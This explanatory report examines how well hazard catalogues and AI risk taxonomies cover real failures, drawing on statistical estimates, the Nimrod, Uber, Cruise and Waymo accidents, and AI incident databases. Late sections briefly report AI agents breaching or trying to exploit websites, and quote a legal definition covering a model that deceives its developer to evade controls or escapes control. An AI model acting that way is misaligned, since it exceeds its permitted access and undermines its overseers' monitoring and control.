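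Testers can also extrapolate how far the risk would fall if they ran more inputs, which gives them a better reason to stop than a run of inputs that reveals nothing new. But the bound applies only to inputs chosen the way the fuzzer chooses them, and users and attackers choose differently. Testers also need a way to recognise an error. A crash is obvious, but a function that subtracts one when it should add one may run ten million times without any visible sign of the error.

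### What two teams can learn from their overlap

A team normally writes each hazard down once, so a hazard analysis provides little of the frequency data that Good–Turing estimation uses. If two teams analyse the same system separately, they can instead use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazards both missed. This method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark and release the animals they catch, then count how many in a second catch have marks.

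Say one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all hazards, its 40 imply a total of 60:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so the estimate is that 10 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that the first team was as likely to find a hazard the second team missed as one the second team found. This is doubtful, because hazards vary in how obvious they are, and some occur to nobody. Suppose the system has 100 hazards, 40 of which involve maintenance work that neither team considered. The teams could find 40 and 30 of the other 60, with 20 in common. They would then estimate a total of 60 hazards, with 10 still unseen, when the true number unseen is 50.

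Shared blind spots are common enough to plan for. Alexander and colleagues warn that testers may misunderstand requirements in the same ways as programmers, in which case the tests would miss the resulting faults. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which independently written programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

Teams can reduce this problem by using different methods or people with different backgrounds, but that can bias the estimate the other way. If one team looks mainly at components and the other mainly at commands, their lists will overlap little even if together they have found nearly everything, and the estimated total will be too high.

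In the comparison of FMEA and STPA on the collision avoidance system, the estimate of missed hazards depends heavily on which findings count as the same. The table of matches has 11 shared findings, 11 found only with STPA and 8 found only with FMEA. That gives an estimated 22 × 19 / 11 = 38 hazards in all, of which the analysts missed 8. Two pairs of findings look alike but went unmatched. If each pair is the same finding worded differently, there are 13 shared findings, the total falls to about 32, and only 4 are missing, half as many. Both analyses also missed the case where a driver touches the brake pedal briefly and switches off automatic braking, and neither estimate allows for this shared blind spot.

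### Combinations of ordinary things

Many rare failures involve ordinary things in an unusual combination. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Training data will include plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not this arrangement.

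The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. With ten factors, such as weather, light and road surface, and four possible values for each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 situations. Running one simulated test a minute, a developer would need about two years to try them all. An eleventh factor with four values would raise that to about eight years.

Testers therefore often settle for covering every pair of values, such as "snow" with "night" and "snow" with "cyclist". Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so 30 well-chosen tests can cover them all. The same 30 tests give very different coverage figures when measured against other totals.

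| Measured against | Number | Covered by the 30 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 720 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 7,680 | Less than half |
| Complete situations | 1,048,576 | 0.003% |

This small effort guarantees that if any two listed values always cause a failure when they occur together, at least one test will trigger it. It doesn't guarantee this for failures that need three values. Alexander and colleagues imagine a robot car that can't tell people from lifelike statues. It skids and hits one pedestrian to avoid three mannequins. That failure needs a skid, a pedestrian and mannequins together, and few developers would have listed mannequins.

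Pair coverage is one form of what Alexander and colleagues call situation coverage, a measure of the share of possible situations that a set of tests has put the robot in. A developer can measure it from how each test was set up, such as whether the map contains a parked car, or from what happens during the test, such as whether the robot overtakes the parked car. The first method is easier, but a robot can pass a series of tests that contain every listed object without ever facing a difficult situation.

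*Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, describes a standard test that Waymo's engineers ran on a track, in which a child-sized mannequin comes out from behind parked cars. The car's sensors detected the mannequin before it was hidden, and the car slowed down early. To create the sudden appearance the test was designed for, the engineers added two more vehicles, blocked the view underneath them, and removed a junction from the car's map. The car avoided a collision in every version. Slowing down early is good driving, but it meant that the emergency never arose in the original test, so a report that the test had covered "child runs out from behind an obstruction" would have been misleading.

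With situation coverage, developers can define the factors and have a computer generate the combinations. The resulting tests are less likely to repeat the designers' assumptions than tests that people write one at a time. Developers can also check how good a measure is by planting faults in the robot's software and counting how many the tests reveal. Even so, Alexander and colleagues accept that testing alone cannot justify claiming fewer than one dangerous software failure in 10,000 hours. They recommend situation coverage as one piece of evidence among several.

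### Weighting by frequency or by harm

The estimates so far count all failures equally. This suits a developer who wants to know how often something will go wrong, but it is a poor guide to how much harm will result, because most failures are minor. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports to the regulator, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Researchers at IIHS looked at 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police.

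In a hypothetical record of 1,000 incidents, 990 are scrapes that cost $1,000 each, nine are injuries that cost $100,000 each, and one is a death valued at $5 million. A specification that deals with everything except the death covers 99.9% of the incidents but only 27% of the harm. The crash list Mobileye used has a milder version of this gap, because running into a stopped car is more common than losing control but does less total harm.

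Weighting by harm better reflects the purpose of a safety specification, but it makes the coverage figure much less stable. If deaths occur on average once per 1,000 incidents, about 37% of records of 1,000 incidents will contain no deaths. With one of those records, the same specification would cover 100% of the recorded harm. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably not see a grand prize, and would badly misjudge the value of a ticket.

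Weights taken from human driving may also be wrong for a driverless car. Waymo's comparison by crash type estimates how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash between vehicles | Share of injury crashes, human drivers | Share of injury crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 39% | 8% |
| Front of one into rear of another | 17% | 48% |

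Waymo's cars had fewer crashes of both types, but the reduction was much greater at intersections. Being hit from behind is harder for a car to prevent. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the insurers' study, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A specification weighted by human crashes would get most of its credit for addressing a problem that now causes few of the remaining injuries.

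### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera misreads a scene or a driver misuses a feature in a foreseeable way. It divides scenarios into four areas, separating those developers know about from those they don't.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
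| Hazardous | They change the design and test whether the risk has fallen | They search for these scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving |
| Not hazardous | They confirm that the system behaves safely | These do no harm, but developers may find some while searching |

Developers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until what remains is acceptable. Coverage of a catalogue measures progress only on the known ones. Good–Turing and capture-recapture methods estimate how much is left in the unknown ones. Once a scenario is known, developers still have to reduce its risk. Waymo knew about closed freeway lanes by June 2026, and they were still a hazard for its cars in November.

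Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the terminology of industry safety standards still emphasizes reducing risk from specifically identified hazards. This made more sense when a human driver could handle the others. ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios as a separate category, but developers have to set and justify their own target for how rare harm from those scenarios should be.

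Developers increasingly look for unknown scenarios by extracting them from recorded driving and storing them in databases, so they need to measure how much a database covers. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask separately whether the scenarios cover all the conditions in which the car is supposed to operate and whether they include everything relevant in the recordings. Software that picks out lane changes and braking, for example, may discard a stretch of driving that fits neither. The researchers applied their measures to more than 200,000 scenarios of ten kinds, taken from recordings of German motorways.

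They found that coverage could reach 100% under certain conditions, and that where it fell short, the measures showed which data or scenarios to add. They left for later research whether the recordings themselves are complete. For example, a database that includes every second of a recording made on dry roads has no data on icy ones.

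## How have real accidents escaped a list of hazards?

After an accident, investigators can compare what went wrong with what the developers had written down beforehand. In each of the four cases below, someone had already named the danger, at least in general terms, but the people responsible still did not produce a machine that avoided it. There are no accident reports for hazards that engineers controlled, so these cases can show how coverage fails but not how often it does.

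### The Nimrod hazard that stayed open

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air on a routine mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, attributes the fire in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed, hot cross-feed pipe. The review's terms of reference, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, included the aircraft's hazard analysis and its 2005 safety case.

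The aerospace company BAE Systems had drawn up the safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. Hazard H73 on the list was a fire around the cross-feed duct. Haddon-Cave's review found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 had both labels, and nobody had assessed it properly. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready to sign off.

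This list could have counted as 100% covered, because every hazard had an entry, or as at most 60% covered, because BAE Systems had closed no more than that. H73 had both labels, so the two groups overlap and can't be added to get 70%. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the review's verdict that the safety case "missed the key dangers". It missed the fire even though that hazard had a number on the list. Only the first of the four meanings of "covered" applied, since the catalogue had a category for the fire but nobody had turned it into a requirement that would prevent one.

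Unlike the valve fault at the Danish distillation plant, which had a recorded response, H73 was visibly open, so anyone who checked the status of each entry could have seen the problem. The review criticised a culture of "paper safety". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the qualities the review wanted in future safety cases, including being succinct and easy to understand. An open hazard is harder to overlook in a shorter document.

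### The pedestrian Uber's test car never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system was travelling at about 45 mph on a test route in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any marked crossing. It was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

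According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, and reported no sensor failure. Its software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", and predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of its category. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It also assumed that anything in "other" would stay where it was.

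| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
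| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software erased the evidence of this each time it changed her category. The residual category made the problem worse, because the software assumed that an object it could not identify would not move.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before responding, in case it was a false alarm or the operator took over. The operator received no alert during that second. When it ended, the car still could not avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of one. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

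By a rough calculation, braking hard from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph. (This uses Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s² and the faster build-up of braking that it allowed after the crash, and ignores any delay in the brakes.)

The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", people who cross outside a marked crossing. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman in this accident as one.

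Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its operators practised for jaywalkers on a closed course with motorised dummies, and they told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operator training therefore covered jaywalking, but the software had no rule for it, which is a failure of coverage in the second sense. The emergency braking rule failed in the third sense, because it existed but was wrong.

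Uber could have replied that the operator covered the hazard. The NTSB's findings partly support this. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

A specification can reasonably give a task to a person, but then somebody has to check that the person can and does perform it. Uber had banned its operators from using phones, but it rarely reviewed the video of them. In autumn 2017 it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, to avoid possible interference between the radars. A table that listed "operator takes over" as the response to "jaywalking pedestrian" would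 have looked complete without showing any of these problems.

Uber's own crash record would not have exposed the gap either. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The test car had not hit a pedestrian in any of the 37. Anyone who based a catalogue on this record would have given most attention to collisions from behind.

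### What happened after the impact in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from traffic lights. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her less than a second later at 18.6 mph, ran over her, and stopped.

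About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped when the software detected a slipping wheel. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains the rule behind this movement. After a collision, the software chose between pulling over and staying still, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, the engineering firm Exponent found that the root cause of the second movement was that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, which called for pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have let it stop, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

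Cruise's software treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so unlike Uber's, it did not need to recognise the woman as one at this stage. According to Exponent, the software's inconsistent classification of her therefore did not contribute to the dragging. But it still chose its response according to a category, the type of collision, and as in Uber's case, a misclassification led to the wrong response.

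The US crash list helps little with such a failure because its scenarios describe only what leads up to a crash. A collision with a pedestrian has the same entry whether the car then stays still or drags the person down the street. NHTSA (2026) uses similar categories in slides about crashes of automated cars. One category, "Same Direction – Angle, Sideswipe", includes a case in which a passenger opened a door into a passing vehicle. The category records how the vehicles were placed but not that someone was getting out. A developer could write a correct rule for avoiding every crash on the 2007 list and still have no rule for the seconds after an impact. Coverage therefore fails in the first sense for the dragging case.

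Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that Cruise left the dragging of the pedestrian out of the reports it sent NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash, and included it a month after the crash. Anyone who compiled a catalogue from the first two reports would have recorded an ordinary collision with a pedestrian and missed the dragging.

Cruise's specification had a rule for what to do after a collision. Cruise describes the defect as the car pulling over when this was "not the desired post-collision response", which suggests that the rule was right and the software misapplied it. That would be a failure in the fourth sense. Koopman instead blames the rule, arguing that a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath the car.

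Koopman's reading is more convincing. The car's body blocks its view of the space below it, so mistakes about the impact are foreseeable, and a rule that lets the car drive on despite them is unsafe. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, which also suggests that the design was inadequate. The manoeuvre's goal is called a "minimal risk condition", which may have made the rule sound safer than it was. Koopman notes that the industry's definition requires a stable stop but not the lowest possible risk.

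### Waymo and the stopped school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and wait until it turns off its red lights and folds in its stop arm. This hazard can be identified without an accident. In 2018, Uber's operators could use a tablet to record events of interest on the road, and the NTSB gives a stopped school bus as an example.

NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo robotaxi had driven around a stopped school bus (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo finished a software fix on 17 November and announced a recall on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school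 districts. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles and that Austin's school district knew of 20 violations that school year.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for school buses, then moved off while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. A test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a success. Waymo also mentions features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, so a rule about getting out of the way may have conflicted with the rule about waiting.

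The defect also seems to have come from a software update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall applies to software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. If an update did introduce the defect, evidence that the cars obeyed the rule in July would not have reliably shown whether they obeyed it in September.

Waymo's case is a failure in the fourth sense, because the category and a correct rule existed but the cars broke the rule. Whether the fix worked is still uncertain. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with an inquiry into the recall, which covers nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*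 (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is hidden. Most of those NHTSA counted came after the fix, but opening an inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed.

About 13 weeks passed between the August release and the completed fix, and about 50 weeks between the fix and the new inquiry, so the incident counts for the two periods can't be compared directly. If 60% of the incidents came in the longer period, for example, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, although schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation. Even at a much lower rate, some cars would still have been breaking a rule that Waymo accepts.

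### Would anyone have written these entries beforehand?

After an accident, it is easy to describe the entry that would have prevented it. Some of Cruise's staff made a version of this objection, calling it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track the woman through such a crash. One described the idea as an "insane hypothetical". One can test the objection by separating what people had written before each event from what was still missing.

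| Case | Already written down | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | A fire around the cross-feed duct, H73 | A proper assessment and a way to prevent the fire |
| Uber | Jaywalking pedestrians, in operator training | "Pedestrians may cross anywhere" and "keep an object's history when its category changes" |
| Cruise | Collisions, with a choice of responses | "Do not move until you know that nobody is under the car" |
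| Waymo | The duty to stop for a school bus and wait | Software that kept to the rule, and tests that lasted until the bus was ready to leave |

The objection fails for the Nimrod and Waymo, because the Nimrod's hazard was already in its safety case and Waymo's was already in the law. It is also weak for Uber, which was already training people for the situation its software could not handle. The two missing rules are short and would apply to many other crossings. Uber added both after the Tempe crash. When it simulated that crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Uber already knew which crash the software had to avoid, and it does not show how many other crashes the new software would prevent.

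The Cruise crash is a harder test. Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar defect and a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between about 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without learning of the problem.

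But nobody had to predict the whole sequence. A catalogue could have included a more general entry, such as "A person may be under the car after a collision." An entry about a Nissan that throws a pedestrian into the next lane would be far too specific, and the catalogue would need many others like it. Koopman describes another way the crash could have happened, in which the woman sees the Nissan coming and runs back into the Cruise car's path.

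An analyst could also have reached the general entry by asking when a command to pull over would be unsafe. We cannot know whether a team at Cruise would have thought of it, but it did not take unusual imagination. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman, but that an alert driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

Hindsight is more misleading about the problems the missing rules would have caused. Uber delayed emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. A Cruise car that stays still after every bump can block a street, and San Francisco had already complained about the company's cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews. Investigators describe the injury a rule might have prevented without describing the rear-end collisions or delayed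 ambulances it might have caused.

After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. That suggests removing the delay was less of a problem than Uber had feared, but Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop. At the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe, the car would have had to recognise hazards from further away, and unnecessary hard braking would have been more dangerous.

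## What do AI incident databases say about the lists of AI risks?

The Uber and Nimrod accidents led to official investigations that took months. Most AI failures lead only to a news story, and several public databases collect these stories. A developer could check a list of AI risks against the real events in one of these databases, but would first need to know how events get into it and who labels them.

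### How an incident gets into a database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. Volunteer editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

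AIAAIC also accepts public submissions but covers algorithms and automation more generally. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that doesn't use submissions. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software retrieves news events tagged with AI-related terms, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents from AIID and collects no reports of its own.

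| Database | How a report gets in | Who labels it | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submission, then review by editors | People for some schemes, a language model for another | Incident numbers up to 1828 in November |
| AIAAIC | Public submission and the project's own collection | The project | 1,478 entries in one research data set |
| OECD monitor | Automatic search of the news | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November |
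| MIT tracker | Taken from AIID | A language model | 1,600 incidents |

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is by far the largest database, partly because it includes harms that have not happened, labelled as hazards. On 10 November 2026, these included a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. The labels can also be wrong. The monitor's summary of a police warning in Hyderabad mentions significant financial fraud, but the explanation of its label states that no harm has occurred.

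Editors also affect what a database contains. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) describes the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026. Faked videos around Kosovo's election had prompted Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 incidents in the political influence group came from Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

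### What the labels record

AIID hosts several labelling schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One scheme, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies harms. It separates tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur. Its categories include physical harm, financial loss and human rights violations. By 2024, 214 incidents had these labels, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

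The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme classifies the causes of AI incidents. A coder records what the system was for, what technology it used, and what technical fault led to the harm. News stories seldom give such details, so the coder marks each label as "known" or, if it is an informed guess, "potential". Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* reports that when about 12% of the database had been covered, roughly half the labels were "potential".

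Incident 72 shows how the schemes differ. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated the post into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Pittaras and McGregor list the system's goal as translation, its methods as a neural network and distributional learning, and the causes of the failure as distributional bias and limited training data. A coder using CSET's scheme would record a harm that has already occurred, probably a human rights violation, and would have to decide whether an arrest is a tangible loss.

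A developer working from the GMF labels might write a rule about testing translation on Arabic dialects, while someone working from the harm might ask which translations could cause a person to lose their freedom. The labels leave out the police decision to arrest someone based on a machine translation, although a rule against such arrests could have prevented the harm even if the translation was wrong.

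The MIT tracker uses the MIT AI Risk Repository's domains, which researchers designed to sort risks. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports that these domains have no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage. Mylius therefore added a separate severity scale with ten kinds of harm, adapted from CSET's scheme. Without this scale, the tracker would have labeled the risk domain of a fatal crash but not the death.

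### What developers and researchers list

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers write about with the incidents in AIID. The developers' risks came from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. In July 2024 the team collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of these sections had no real content, mostly because developers had left the template unchanged.

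The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract risks from the remaining cards, which left 2,863 distinct risks after they removed duplicates. They compared these developers' risks with 967 risks from the first version of the MIT repository and 869 incidents that AIID had recorded by January 2025. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven domains, while the repository's risks kept their human-assigned labels.

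| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, and failures of AI systems themselves (two domains) | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm, including governance failure | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

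The 40% comes from subtracting the researchers' other five shares from 100%. Discrimination and toxicity account for 27% of incidents, and AI system failures account for 24%.

Rao and colleagues conclude that governance, societal impact and threats to human agency, which researchers emphasise, together account for less than 15% of incidents. The last two rows of the table add up to 6%, so their figure seems to include privacy and security, which would bring the total to 14%.

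They also report that malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of incidents and that researchers and developers pay them too little attention. Together these domains account for 35% of incidents, 23% of researchers' risks and 14% of developers' risks. However, discrimination and toxicity is the largest single domain among incidents.

Even when developers mention a risk of misuse, they can be too vague to help. One model card included the warning that a video model "outputs realistic faces". This warning could refer to a romance scam, a faked political speech or many other harms, and it doesn't suggest a particular safeguard.

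The developers' percentages partly reflect which model cards developers copy most, because Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risks for this comparison, including duplicates. A warning that a thousand developers copied counts a thousand times.

### Could the study have found a missing category?

Incidents that fit none of the seven domains would weaken a coverage claim more than a domain that gets too little attention would. A developer who writes a correct rule for every entry has a rule for fraud whether the list mentions it once or fifty times.

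The study can show that a list of risks has the wrong emphasis, but not that it is missing a category. The instructions to GPT-4o required it to put each incident in exactly one of the seven domains and did not offer "none of these", so every classified incident had to fit.

Forced sorting can hide a gap in a taxonomy. Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' risks with an older taxonomy from Google DeepMind, which has no category for failures of AI systems themselves. Those risks ended up under representation and toxicity, which grew to more than 62% of the total, compared with 44% for the similar domain in the MIT taxonomy. Anyone who saw only the DeepMind results might have concluded that developers worry mostly about offensive or biased output. The researchers recognised the problem because they had also used the MIT taxonomy, which includes the missing category.

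Even the findings about emphasis depend on whether people or a model did the labelling. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the MIT repository, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. It put 32 risks under malicious use that people had put elsewhere, about 3% of the list. The gap between researchers' risks and incidents in that domain is only 5 percentage points. People labelled the risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents, so some of that gap could come from the labelling. The developers' gap, 4% against 22%, is too large to explain this way.

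Mylius's labels, made with a different language model, give a different ranking. The AI Incident Database shows 283 incidents under malicious use, 261 under system failures and 219 under discrimination and toxicity. Rao's 27% implies about 235 incidents of discrimination and toxicity among 869, which is more than Mylius's tool put in that category after labelling at least 948.

Human experts disagree too. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers independently labelled ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a level conventionally called "fair". The organisers chose at least one incident from each of the seven domains, so the pilot tested how consistently people use the categories, not whether any are missing.

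### Harms that the press misses

A risk that appears often in researchers' lists but rarely in the news may be unimportant, or the news may be a poor way to detect it. If an AI system gradually worsens the quality of jobs, for example, there may be no single day on which a journalist can report an incident. Rao and colleagues therefore treat researchers' attention to such slow harms as foresight.

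Other harms stay hidden because the people affected do not know that an AI system was involved. AIID's additions in mid-2026 include an allegation that hiring software secretly scored job applicants. Rejected applicants could hardly have reported the scoring before someone discovered it. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which was added about five years after it happened.

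Researchers listed some harms before AI systems could cause them. Systems that pursue their own goals accounted for less than 1% of the incidents Rao and colleagues studied. By November 2026, the OECD monitor was reporting that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health department website in June, and that the prime minister had announced an AI safety regulator in response. AI agents that a safety-testing firm was evaluating had also tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Someone writing a specification only from incidents up to January 2025 would have had little reason to cover either kind of event.

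According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of reported incidents from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell. A list weighted to match the incidents reported in 2021 would therefore have had the wrong emphasis by 2025.

### What the law requires developers to report

Mandatory reports could reveal incidents that never reach the press, but only if they meet the legal definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare several such definitions. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

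- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

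Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

These definitions leave out most of what the public databases contain, including the Facebook mistranslation, ordinary deepfake scams and biased hiring tools. If nobody was injured, the theft of a model's weights would not be reportable under the first clause, and an agent that escaped its developer's control and broke into a website would not meet the third. Only the deception clause covers events before any harm, and it has two further conditions.

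The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly in one respect, because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination could count. The definition does not include near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

A catalogue based on legal reports would have different gaps from one based on news. It might include a deception that a developer found internally and no journalist heard about, but it would contain few of the ordinary harms that fill AIID. Some researchers want mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this would burden both developers and the authorities, especially if people had to read every report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws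 on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers how voluntary channels could work alongside mandatory thresholds.

### Testing a taxonomy against later incidents

A database that records when incidents happened allows a fairer test. A researcher could fix a taxonomy's categories and definitions as of a certain date, then ask people to sort later incidents into them, with "none of these" as an allowed answer. The share of incidents given that answer would directly measure how often reported events fell outside the taxonomy, a rate that missing-mass estimates can only predict.

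Suppose sorters examine 300 later incidents and find that 15 fit no category, so the taxonomy fails to cover 5% of them. If all 300 fit instead, the researcher can be about 95% confident that the true share of misfits is below 1% (roughly 3/300), as long as the incidents are a random sample and the sorters choose "none of these" whenever no category fits.

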